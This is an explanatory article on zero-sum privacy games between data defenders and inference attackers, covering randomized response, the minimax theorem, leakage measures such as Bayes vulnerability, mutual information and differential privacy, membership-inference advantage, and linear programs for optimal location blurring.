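# Zero-sum games between privacy attackers and defenders: leakage as the defender's loss, inference as the attacker's gain

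## What is a privacy game, and what makes it zero-sum?

A privacy game is a mathematical model of a conflict over information. One player, the defender, holds a secret and releases something that depends on it, such as a location sent to a map service or an answer to a survey. The other player, the attacker, sees the release and tries to work out the secret. The game is zero-sum when the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, so one number describes the outcome for both. Researchers use these models to decide how a defender should blur a release and calculate how much an attacker can still learn from it.

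### One secret answer

In a small example of a privacy game, a person has a secret yes/no answer to an embarrassing question. Before the person reports anything, the attacker considers "yes" and "no" equally likely; these probabilities are the attacker's prior. The person then reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4, which takes at most two coin flips. The person flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the person flips again and reports "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The report is true half the time because the first flip lands tails, and another quarter of the time because the second flip happens to match the true answer.

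The mechanism is the rule that turns the secret into the report. A channel is the same rule written as a table, with a row for each secret and a column for each report; here every entry is 3/4 or 1/4. An attacker who sees "yes" updates the prior by Bayes' rule to get the posterior, which is 3/4 for a true "yes" and 1/4 for a true "no". An inference attack is any rule that maps a report to a guess. The obvious attack is to repeat the report, which is right three times in four, while a guess made without the report is right half the time. The difference between those two success rates is one of several measures of leakage.

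Differential privacy describes the same mechanism without a prior. A mechanism satisfies it at level epsilon if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e to the power epsilon. In the example, switching the secret from "no" to "yes" raises the probability of a "yes" report from 1/4 to 3/4, a factor of three, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. A report can change the attacker's odds by at most that factor. With the same epsilon, a "yes" report can raise the attacker's probability that the secret is "yes" from 1/2 to 3/4 or from 1/10 to 1/4, depending on the prior.

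### Strategies and equilibrium

The example becomes a game once both sides can choose. Suppose the person defending the secret can tell the truth or lie, and the attacker can guess the reported answer or its opposite. The payoff is the probability that the attacker guesses right, which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low.

| | Attacker repeats the report | Attacker reverses the report |
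|---|---|---|
| Defender tells the truth | 1 | 0 |
| Defender lies | 0 | 1 |

A pure strategy is one definite action, a single row or column of this table. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with stated probabilities, and truthful reporting with probability 3/4 is an example: it mixes truth and lie in the ratio three to one. If the defender tells the truth with probability $p$ and the attacker repeats the report with probability $q$, the attacker succeeds with probability

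$$U(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's current one. Against $p = 3/4$ the formula reduces to $1/4 + q/2$, so the attacker's best response is to repeat every report, for a success rate of 3/4. The defender's best response to an attacker who always repeats is to lie every time, and the attacker's best response to that is to reverse every report. In any pair of pure strategies, one player can do better by switching. At $p = q = 1/2$ neither can, because the attacker's success rate stays at 1/2 if only one player deviates.

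Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is also a saddle point. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2022) recall in *Information Leakage Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but some have none in pure strategies.

### The minimax theorem

A game like this may not have a single value, because the payoff can depend on who moves first. Suppose one player picks $x$ between 0 and 1 to maximise $(x-y)^2$, and the other picks $y$ in the same range to minimise it. If the minimiser moves second, they can copy $x$ and hold the payoff to 0. If the minimiser moves first, their best choice is $y = 1/2$, which limits the payoff to 1/4.

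John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives conditions under which this gap disappears. Write $\Delta$ for the defender's set of strategies and $A$ for the attacker's. Both sets must be convex, meaning that any blend of two strategies in the set also belongs to it, and compact, which here means bounded and inclusive of their own edges. The payoff $U$ must be continuous. It must also be convex in the minimiser's strategy, so that a blend of two strategies never costs the minimiser more than the average of their separate costs, and concave in the maximiser's, so that a blend never earns the maximiser less than the average. Then

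$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\max_{\alpha \in A} U(\delta,\alpha) = \max_{\alpha \in A}\min_{\delta \in \Delta} U(\delta,\alpha).$$

The squared-distance game fails the test because its payoff is convex in the maximiser's choice, and the theorem requires it to be concave. If the maximiser instead picks 0 or 1 by a fair coin, the expected payoff is at least 1/4 whatever $y$ is, and the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. In the truth-or-lie game, the payoff is linear in both $p$ and $q$. A linear function is both convex and concave, so the theorem applies directly. Privacy games tend to need the general form of the theorem because leakage is often not linear.

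The common number is the value of the game. A defender who plays the equilibrium mechanism limits the attacker's gain to at most that value against every inference attack, including ones the defender did not anticipate. An attacker who plays the equilibrium attack gains at least that value against every mechanism available to the defender. The defender's guarantee matters because, as Shokri (2014) points out in *Privacy Games*, a mechanism tuned to resist one particular inference algorithm may not deliver the privacy it promises, since an observer can tailor the attack to the mechanism. Both guarantees hold only for the prior and the payoff specified in the game.

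Defenders and attackers seldom move at the same time. Privacy is usually a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it before responding. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason: a data custodian typically has to disclose a mechanism to convince regulators or the public that it is private. In a zero-sum game, disclosing the strategy doesn't hurt the defender, because the leader's guaranteed value equals the minimax value. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, applies this standard result to a defender who announces a random placement of test computations. In the truth-or-lie game, a person who announces $p$ lets the attacker succeed with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger, so the best choice is $p = 1/2$ and the value is still 1/2. The attacker learns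 $p$ but not the outcome of the coin flip, which would let them guess right every time.

### Why privacy invites the zero-sum form

*Protecting Location Privacy* (Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) measures a phone user's privacy by the attacker's error, for instance the distance between the user's real position and the attacker's estimate of it. Shokri (2014) calls the user's privacy and the attacker's error "two sides of the same coin". The game is zero-sum because the user wants this error to be large, the attacker wants it to be small, and the payoff includes nothing else.

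Assuming a zero-sum game also helps defenders who do not know what an attacker is after. Bon and colleagues start from a privacy function, a score that the defender assigns to each possible attacker decision, and prove that the most damaging Bayesian attacker is one who tries to minimise that score. By definition, this attacker chooses the decision that leaves the defender the least privacy on average, so an attacker with any other aim cannot leave less. A defender who plans for the zero-sum opponent has therefore planned for the worst case, whatever the attacker's aim. However, the average is taken over the attacker's own beliefs, so the result does not help a defender who has misjudged what the attacker already knows.

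If leakage is the only payoff, the defender has no reason to release anything useful. The equilibrium report in the truth-or-lie game is pure noise, and a defender allowed to say nothing would get the same 1/2. The game therefore also needs someone who has a use for the release. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (Bell, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit with three agents: Alice designs the mechanism, Bob uses the output for legitimate statistics, and Eve uses it to learn about the underlying data.

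The survey shows how Alice can serve Bob without revealing everything to Eve. Bob wants to know the share $s$ of the population whose true answer is "yes". The expected share of "yes" reports is $3s/4 + (1-s)/4$, or $1/4 + s/2$. If 40 per cent of a large sample report "yes", Bob can estimate that the true share is about 30 per cent. Eve wants one respondent's true answer, and if she assumes that person's report is true, she is wrong a quarter of the time.

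The game can account for usefulness and stay zero-sum if usefulness is treated as a limit on the defender's choices, because the limit shrinks the defender's set of strategies without changing the payoff. Shokri and colleagues let the user set a maximum tolerable loss of service quality. The average loss is linear in the mechanism's probabilities, so the mechanisms within the limit still form a convex set and the minimax theorem still applies.

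The same thing happens if the survey requires reports to be true at least three-quarters of the time. The defender can then choose $p$ only between 3/4 and 1. In equilibrium, the defender chooses $p = 3/4$, which was a poor strategy in the unrestricted game, and the attacker always guesses that the report is true. The value of the game rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Other ways of including utility change the game. Bell and colleagues weigh privacy loss against utility with a single trade-off parameter. In Shokri's 2014 model, the user maximises utility subject to a privacy guarantee. Shokri notes that this game is no longer zero-sum, because the user and the attacker optimise different quantities.

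### Two other things with similar names

In machine-learning papers, a "privacy game" is usually a test protocol, an idea borrowed from cryptography. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) systematises these protocols and uses the membership inference game as its running example. This game tests whether an attacker can tell that a given record was in a model's training data. A challenger draws a training set from a population and flips a fair coin. Depending on the coin, the challenger picks a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The challenger then trains the model and gives the model and the record to the attacker, who guesses how the coin fell. The usual score is the attacker's advantage, which is twice the probability of a correct guess minus one. Blind guessing scores zero and a perfect attack scores one. By the same formula, the attacker in the survey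 has an advantage of 1/2.

The challenger in this protocol follows a script and has no payoff. The training algorithm is a fixed input that nobody chooses to frustrate the attacker, so there is no equilibrium to find. The protocol measures the attacker's side of a privacy game against one given mechanism. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) use it to audit models for leaks and derive the optimal attack from the posterior probability that a record belonged to the training set. In game-theoretic terms, that attack is a best response to the fixed training algorithm.

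Adding a player to a privacy game does not necessarily add a defender. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins with a Challenger and an Inferer, then adds a Fabricator, who alters images imperceptibly so that non-members pass for members. The Fabricator aims to deceive the audit and does not change how much the model leaks.

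The other topic with a similar name is the private computation of equilibria in ordinary games, where privacy is a requirement on the algorithm rather than the payoff, as it is in a zero-sum privacy game. The players compete over something else, such as prices or shared resources, and an algorithm searching for their equilibrium could expose their private data. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (2025) studies games in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games, and presents an algorithm that becomes more accurate and more private as the number of players grows. *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* (2025) bounds what an outside observer can infer about the players' cost functions from the messages they exchange.

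### History

Von Neumann published the minimax theorem in 1928 for payoffs linear in each player's probabilities, and Maurice Sion extended it in 1958 to a wider class of payoffs, which some later privacy games need. The coin-flipping survey descends from randomised response, which S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 and which social scientists have used to ask about drug use and tax evasion. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced differential privacy in 2006. Game theory and privacy research came together in 2012, when Shokri and colleagues modelled location privacy as a zero-sum leader-follower game. The same year, *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* posed the closely related problem of minimising average leakage under a limit on distortion. Alvim and colleagues then built a general theory of games whose payoff is leakage itself, and by 2022 had extended it to differential privacy. Researchers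 also applied zero-sum models to federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) criticised an earlier attack-and-defence game in that field for ignoring the resources an attack requires. The two 2026 frameworks, by Bon and colleagues and by Bell and colleagues, come from Bayesian statistics and share an author, Christian Robert.

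## How can one number be both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain?

The payoff in the truth-or-lie game was the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. In other privacy games the payoff may be measured in bits, kilometres or error rates, but most of them also use a rule to score some kind of guess by the attacker. Leakage is how much the attacker's best expected score improves once the output is visible. The defender's payoff is the same number with a minus sign, so the game is zero-sum by construction. Epsilon is an exception because it isn't calculated by scoring a guess.

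### One guess, right or wrong

Write $\pi(x)$ for the prior probability of the secret $x$, and $C(x,y)$ for the probability that the mechanism outputs $y$ when the secret is $x$. Suppose the attacker gets one guess, which scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before seeing any output, the best guess is the most probable secret, and its expected score is $V(\pi) = \max_x \pi(x)$, the prior Bayes vulnerability. After seeing $y$, the best guess is the secret with the highest posterior probability. Averaging over outputs gives the posterior Bayes vulnerability:

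$$V[\pi,C] = \sum_y \max_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y).$$

In the survey with truthful probability 3/4, each of the two reports contributes 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 to the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. The total is 3/4, compared with 1/2 without a report. These rates assume an attacker who knows the prior and the mechanism and makes no mistakes, so a real attacker with the same information can do no better.

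Additive leakage is the difference between the two vulnerabilities, here 0.25, and has the same units as the score. Multiplicative leakage is their ratio, here 1.5, and has no units. For a fixed prior, $V(\pi)$ does not depend on the defender's choice of mechanism $C$. As Alvim and colleagues note, additive leakage therefore only shifts the posterior vulnerability by a constant and multiplicative leakage only rescales it, so the defender's best strategy is the same under both.

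When the priors differ, additive and multiplicative leakage can rank releases differently. If a release raises the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its additive leakage is 0.0099, below the survey's 0.25, but its multiplicative leakage is 100, above the survey's 1.5.

### Attackers who want something else

Many attackers care about more than being right. A gain function $g(w,x)$ describes their aims by giving the benefit of taking action $w$ when the secret is $x$. The prior and posterior g-vulnerability are the expected gains from the best action:

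$$V_g(\pi) = \max_w \sum_x \pi(x)\,g(w,x), \qquad V_g[\pi,C] = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,g(w,x).$$

Bayes vulnerability is the special case in which the actions are guesses and $g$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) includes another gain function, which gives the attacker $k$ tries. With two tries at a yes/no secret, the attacker always succeeds, with or without the report, so the survey leaks nothing by that measure.

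In a less trivial case, a blackmailer can accuse a respondent of a true "yes" or stay silent. A correct accusation gains 1, a false one loses 2, and silence gains 0. Without a report, the odds are even, so an accusation has an expected value of 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 and the blackmailer stays silent. After a "yes" report, the expected value is 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4, so the blackmailer accuses. Half the reports are "yes", so the average gain is 1/8. If a false accusation loses 4 instead of 2, the blackmailer never accuses and leakage falls to zero, although the mechanism hasn't changed. Multiplicative leakage is undefined here because the gain without a report is zero.

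*Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)* (2017) reports that g-vulnerabilities coincide with all continuous and convex functions of the attacker's probabilities. Convexity keeps average leakage from being negative, because the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior, and a convex function's average over those posteriors is at least its value at the prior. An attacker who can ignore the output therefore never loses, on average, by seeing it. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (2026) replaces the ordinary average of gains with other kinds of mean, which brings alpha-mutual information, a one-parameter family of information measures, into the same scheme.

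### Guessing with probabilities

Mutual information is also the attacker's reduction in loss in a particular game, though its link to guessing seems less direct. The attacker assigns a probability $q(x)$ to every possible secret $x$, instead of naming just one, and has a logarithmic loss of $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits if the true secret is $x$. The loss is 0.415 bits if the attacker gave the true secret a probability of 3/4, 2 bits if they gave it 1/4, and infinite if they ruled it out.

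Suppose the attacker's actual beliefs are $p$. The expected cost of stating $q$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} + \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The first part is the Shannon entropy $H(p)$, which does not depend on $q$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. An honest statement therefore minimizes the sum, and the minimum is $H(p)$.

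Before the output, the attacker's best statement is the prior, at a cost of $H(X)$. After output $y$, it is the posterior, at a cost of $H(X \mid Y=y)$. The expected saving is

$$H(X) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(X \mid Y=y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = I(X;Y),$$

which is the mutual information between the secret and the output. This result appears in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, whose adversary minimises a general cost and for whom leakage is the average fall in that cost. In the survey, the prior costs 1 bit and the posterior costs 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. The leakage is 0.189 bits.

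That figure is easy to confuse with min-entropy leakage because both are in bits, but they apply to different games. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the multiplicative leakage from one-try guessing. For the survey, it is $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.585 bits.

Mutual information is an average over outputs, and its value for a single output can be negative. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) reviews a program whose secret takes three values with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program outputs $a$ for the common value and $b$ for the others. After $b$, the attacker has eliminated the likeliest secret and is left with two equally likely ones. Entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1, so the leakage appears to be −0.33 bits even though the attacker has learned something. Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using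 the same distribution both to guide the attacker's guess and to judge how good that guess is. Judging both guesses by the updated distribution gives a loss of 4 bits after $b$ for an attacker who kept the prior and 1 bit for one who uses the posterior, so the output is worth 3 bits. Averaged over both outputs, either method gives 0.54 bits, so the distinction does not affect a game whose payoff is an average.

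A defender who limits mutual information also limits attackers with other aims. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for any cost function whose absolute value never exceeds $L$, the attacker's average saving is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,L\sqrt{I(X;Y)}$, with the information measured in natural units. This bound is loose. The survey leaks 0.131 natural units, so with a cost of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the bound is 1.02, while the true saving is 0.25. Changing the costs to ½ and −½ describes the same game and halves the bound to 0.51, which is still more than the 0.5 an attacker would gain from seeing the true answer. The bound becomes informative only when very little leaks. At 0.0001 natural units, the halved version limits the improvement in guessing to about 1.4 percentage points.

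### Distance from the truth

For a secret such as a location, a near miss can be almost as damaging as an exact hit. The natural score is then the one from the location game, the expected distance between the guess and the truth:

$$\sum_y \min_{\hat{x}} \sum_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,d(\hat{x},x).$$

Leakage is the amount by which the output reduces the attacker's inference error. In *Quantifying Location Privacy*, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2011) distinguish an attack's accuracy, certainty and correctness. They argue that correctness, the expected estimation error, determines a user's privacy. An attacker can be certain of the wrong location, in which case the user still has some protection.

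The choice of distance changes the attack as well as the score. Suppose the posterior puts a person at kilometre 0 of a road with probability 0.4, at kilometre 9 with probability 0.3 and at kilometre 10 with probability 0.3. An attacker scored only on exact hits guesses kilometre 0. An attacker who wants to be close guesses kilometre 9, which is exactly right less often but has an expected error of 3.9 km, against 5.7 km for kilometre 0.

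When the secret is yes or no, every wrong guess is equally wrong. If a wrong guess counts as distance 1, the inference error is one minus the attacker's success rate, and the survey reduces it from 0.5 to 0.25.

### True positives minus false positives

When the secret is whether a record belongs to a dataset, researchers usually report the membership advantage, which is the attacker's advantage in the membership inference game. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, also express it as the difference between two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom the attacker calls members. Since a fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a member or a fresh record,

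$$2\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{FPR})\right] - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

The survey fits this form if a true answer of "yes" counts as membership. An attacker who guesses that the reported answer is true has a true-positive rate of 3/4 and a false-positive rate of 1/4. The difference is again 0.5, twice the additive leakage.

Yeom and colleagues draw the fresh record from the whole population, including people in the training set, so that the attacker's advantage comes only from what the model reveals. If they excluded those people, an attacker could gain some advantage without looking at the model, by noting which records were likely to have been sampled.

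The advantage weighs finding a member and avoiding a false alarm equally, but an attacker may not. *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues, 2024) generalises it to attackers with their own weights and priors. A defender rarely knows either, so the paper measures privacy by the lowest expected cross-entropy any attacker can reach. This is again the logarithmic loss, applied to the membership of each record.

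### Why epsilon is different

Differential privacy does not start from a guess. The epsilon of a channel is the largest log-ratio between two entries in the same column:

$$\varepsilon(C) = \max_{y,\;x\sim x'} \ln\frac{C(x,y)}{C(x',y)},$$

where $x \sim x'$ means that the two secrets are neighbours, such as two datasets that differ in one person's record. The formula contains no prior and no average over outputs. One output that separates one pair of neighbours sets the value, however rarely it occurs. Alvim and colleagues still build zero-sum games on epsilon, by making it the attacker's payoff directly. Their attacker tries to make some pair of secrets as distinguishable as possible under some output.

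Average and worst-case measures can rank mechanisms in opposite orders. For example, a mechanism might reveal the true answer with probability 1/100 and otherwise output nothing. With even odds, it raises the chance of a correct guess only from 0.5 to 0.505 and leaks 0.01 bits. It is far more private than the survey by either average, so a defender minimising average leakage would choose it. But it never outputs "yes" when the truth is "no", so its epsilon is infinite, and a defender minimising epsilon would choose the survey, whose epsilon is 1.10.

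The same problem arises when evaluating attacks. An attacker who identifies 1 per cent of members without any false positives has an advantage of only 0.01, but is right about every person named. Lassila and colleagues therefore test their membership attacks across the full range of false-positive rates, paying particular attention to low ones.

A small epsilon also doesn't imply that few bits leak. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* proves this with a counting query. Suppose a database holds the yes/no answers of 102,300 people, linked so that the number of "yes" answers is always a multiple of 100, with every multiple equally likely. The defender publishes the count with random noise that satisfies differential privacy at epsilon 0.1, a strict setting. The noise is typically around 10, so an attacker who rounds to the nearest multiple of 100 recovers the exact count about 99.3 per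 cent of the time. The paper's formula gives a leakage of at least 8.9 of the 10 bits in the count. Epsilon limits the effect of changing one person's answer, but here 100 answers change together. If the database holds only one answer, any two values are neighbours, and epsilon limits the leakage to $\varepsilon/\ln 2$ bits.

### From epsilon to an attacker's advantage

Epsilon also limits membership advantage, and researchers have tightened the limit over time. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$. For the survey, this bound is 2, which is useless because no advantage exceeds 1. A later bound by Erlingsson and co-authors, $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, gives 0.67. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues derived the exact figure with a short argument in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020).

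In their strictest test, the attacker knows every record except one and must tell which of two candidates completed the dataset. Differential privacy applies to the event that the attacker says "member" and to the event that the attacker says "non-member":

$$\text{TPR} \le e^\varepsilon\,\text{FPR}, \qquad 1-\text{FPR} \le e^\varepsilon(1-\text{TPR}).$$

Adding the two inequalities and solving for the difference gives

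$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR} \le \frac{e^\varepsilon-1}{e^\varepsilon+1}.$$

The survey has $e^\varepsilon = 3$, so the bound is 2/4 = 0.5, which equals the advantage measured above. Both inequalities are equalities in this case because 3/4 is three times 1/4. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) confirms that the bound is tight, meaning that some mechanisms reach it, though many do not.

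In practice, defenders often allow a small probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^\varepsilon$, which changes the numerator of the bound to $e^\varepsilon - 1 + 2\delta$. The mechanism that reveals the answer one time in a hundred satisfies this looser definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so the bound is 0.01, again equal to the true advantage.

The bound is much less helpful at commonly used values of epsilon. The state-level data from the 2020 US census has an epsilon of 10.6. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) report in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that, under a standard analysis, an attack on a personal attribute there could beat its baseline by more than 99 percentage points. They replace epsilon with the mechanism's whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives, which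 lowers the worst case to 52 points. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the limit falls below 0.001 points.

The prior matters even at a fixed epsilon. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) compares how often an attacker is right when claiming that a record is a member with the prior probability that it is one. At the survey's epsilon, twice the gap between the two is 0.5 for a prior of 1/2, but the paper's formula peaks at about 0.54 for a prior near 0.37, so a fair coin is not the worst case for this measure.

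### The same survey on every scale

The table applies each measure to the survey, first for an attacker who starts with even odds and then for one who starts by believing that only one respondent in ten has a true "yes".

| Measure | Prior of "yes" is 1/2 | Prior of "yes" is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one guess, before and after | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Additive leakage | 0.25 | 0 |
| Multiplicative leakage | 1.5 | 1 |
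| Blackmailer's gain (false accusation costs 2) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.189 bits | 0.070 bits |
| Inference error, before and after | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| True-positive minus false-positive rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Epsilon | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With the lower prior, the one-guess measures show no leakage. Even after a "yes" report, the probability of a true "yes" is only 25 per cent, so the attacker guesses "no" whatever the report. Mutual information still measures the change in the attacker's belief. The last two rows stay the same because they depend only on the channel. A defender who does not know which row matters to the attacker can use pointwise maximal leakage, which *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* defines as the worst ratio over all non-negative gain functions.

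### What the shared payoff assumes

Each of these measures describes what the attacker gains. Treating it as the defender's loss too assumes that both sides score the same event on the same scale. The defender's best mechanism stays the same if the loss is instead a constant plus a positive multiple of the gain, such as £1,000 for each percentage point of attacker success. If the first bit to leak does most of the damage, the loss doesn't have this form, and the two sides may rank randomized strategies differently.

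The defender's harm must also equal the attacker's benefit. In the survey, half of the attacker's correct guesses identify true "no" answers. These may embarrass nobody, but the one-guess payoff counts each one as a full loss for the defender.

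## What is the best way to blur data against an attacker who knows the method?

Suppose an app hides its user's location by sending a three-by-three block of map cells instead of the user's own cell. If the user is always in the middle of the block, an attacker who knows the method can pick the right cell every time, not just the one time in nine that the block's size suggests. Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and Troncoso (2016), in *Privacy Games Along Location Traces*, use this example to argue that a blurring method must hold up against someone who knows exactly how it works. Their solution extends the 2012 location game, in which Shokri and colleagues computed the best blur with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve.

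### The location game

The game takes place on a map divided into regions and has four steps.

1. Nature draws the user's true region $x$ from the user's profile $\pi$, which gives the probability that the user contacts the service from each region.
2. The user's phone reports a region $y$ with probability $C(x,y)$, following a mechanism to which the user has already committed.
3. The attacker, who may be the service itself or an eavesdropper, sees $y$ and guesses a region $\hat{x}$. The attacker knows the profile and the mechanism, but not the true region.
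4. The attacker pays the user $d_p(\hat{x},x)$, the error of the guess.

Committing first costs the user nothing, because the game is zero-sum. To keep the service useful, a second distance, $d_q(y,x)$, measures how much worse the service becomes when the phone reports $y$ instead of $x$, and the user sets a cap $Q$ on its average:

$$\sum_{x,y}\pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,d_q(y,x) \le Q.$$

The two distances depend on the application. For a restaurant finder, $d_q$ might be the number of kilometres between the true and reported regions. For a weather forecast, it is close to zero for any report from the same city, so the user can blur freely within the city. If the user only wants to hide an exact position, $d_p$ can count every wrong guess as 1. Otherwise, it can grow with the distance between the guess and the true position. The basic model assumes that requests are far enough apart in time that one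 reveals nothing about the next.

### The user's linear program

After seeing a report $y$, the attacker chooses the guess with the smallest expected error. Weighted by how often $y$ occurs, that error is

$$v_y = \min_{\hat{x}} \sum_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,d_p(\hat{x},x),$$

and the user's privacy is the sum of $v_y$ over all reports. The user wants the mechanism $C$ that maximises this sum, but the minimum inside it is not linear. Shokri and colleagues get around this by treating each $v_y$ as a variable that the solver can choose, and requiring it to be no larger than the expected error of any single guess. Since the solver is maximising the sum, it pushes each $v_y$ up to the smallest of those errors, which is the minimum in the formula. The full program is

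$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_y v_y\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_y \le \sum_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,d_p(\hat{x},x) \quad \text{for all } \hat{x},y,\\
& \sum_{x,y}\pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,d_q(y,x)\le Q,\\
& \sum_y C(x,y)=1 \ \text{for all } x, \qquad C(x,y)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

With 30 regions, the program has 900 mechanism probabilities, 30 variables $v_y$ and 900 limits of the first kind. Those limits cover every guess the attacker could make after every report, so the program needs no inference algorithm. The user has to estimate what the attacker knows but not how the attacker reasons.

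### The attacker's program and the price of quality

The attacker's side of the game is also a linear program. Let $A(y,\hat{x})$ be the probability that the attacker guesses $\hat{x}$ after seeing $y$. To find the most that a user could gain against this attack, imagine charging the user a price $z$ for each unit of quality loss and refunding $z$ for each unit of the cap. A user who stays within the cap never pays more than the refund, so this accounting cannot understate the user's payoff. In region $x$, the best report for the user is then worth

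$$w_x = \max_y \Big[\sum_{\hat{x}} A(y,\hat{x})\,d_p(\hat{x},x) - z\,d_q(y,x)\Big].$$

The user can therefore gain at most $\sum_x \pi(x)w_x + zQ$ against this attack. The attacker chooses the attack and the price that make this ceiling as low as possible:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_x \pi(x)\,w_x + zQ\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w_x \ge \sum_{\hat{x}} A(y,\hat{x})\,d_p(\hat{x},x) - z\,d_q(y,x) \quad \text{for all } x,y,\\
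& \sum_{\hat{x}} A(y,\hat{x})=1 \ \text{for all } y, \qquad A(y,\hat{x})\ge 0,\quad z\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

This is the dual of the user's program. Linear programming theory guarantees that the two have the same optimal value, so the best mechanism and the best attack form an equilibrium. (The 2012 paper prints the price term with a plus sign, which the 2016 paper by Shokri and colleagues corrects to a minus.)

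Shokri and colleagues describe $z$ as the "exchange rate" between service quality and privacy. If the user raises the cap by a small amount, the attacker's expected error rises by $z$ times that amount. When $z$ is zero, the user already has as much privacy as the profile allows, and accepting a worse service would add none. Bell and colleagues use a multiplier for the reverse trade, the "shadow price of privacy", which is the accuracy that a legitimate user of the data gives up for one more unit of confidentiality.

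### Home or clinic

Suppose a user is at home for 60 per cent of requests and at a clinic for the other 40 per cent. A wrong guess by the attacker counts as an error of 1, and a false report counts as a quality loss of 1. Average quality loss is capped at 0.2, so on average at most one report in five can be false. If the phone reports "clinic" from home with probability $a$ and "home" from the clinic with probability $b$, the cap requires $0.6a + 0.4b \le 0.2$.

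Two simple attacks limit what the user can achieve. An attacker who trusts every report guesses wrong only when the report is false, which is at most 0.2 of the time. An attacker who ignores the reports and always guesses "home" is wrong 0.4 of the time. The value of the game therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the cap and 0.4.

The user can reach that limit by reporting truthfully from home and reporting "home" from the clinic half the time. Out of 100 requests, the user then reports "home" in 80, of which 60 are true, and "clinic" in 20, all of them true. The attacker's best response is to believe every report, which is wrong 20 times in 100, so the value is 0.2. The value rises one for one with the cap until both reach 0.4, then stays flat, because an attacker who always guesses "home" is wrong only 40 times in 100. So $z$ is 1 below a cap of 0.4 and 0 above it.

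At least three mechanisms reach the value of 0.2:

| Mechanism | False reports from home | False reports from the clinic | Attacker's confidence after "home" | Attacker's confidence after "clinic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise home only | 1/3 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Disguise the clinic only | 0 | 1/2 | 75% | 100% |
| Disguise both | 1/6 | 1/4 | 83% | 75% |

Any mechanism with $0.6a+0.4b=0.2$ is optimal. A user who disguises only the clinic reveals half of their clinic visits with certainty. A user who disguises only home never proves that they are at the clinic, but 40 per cent of their reports prove that they are at home. The payoff is the same in both cases, but a user who wants to hide medical treatment would care a great deal which mechanism the solver returned.

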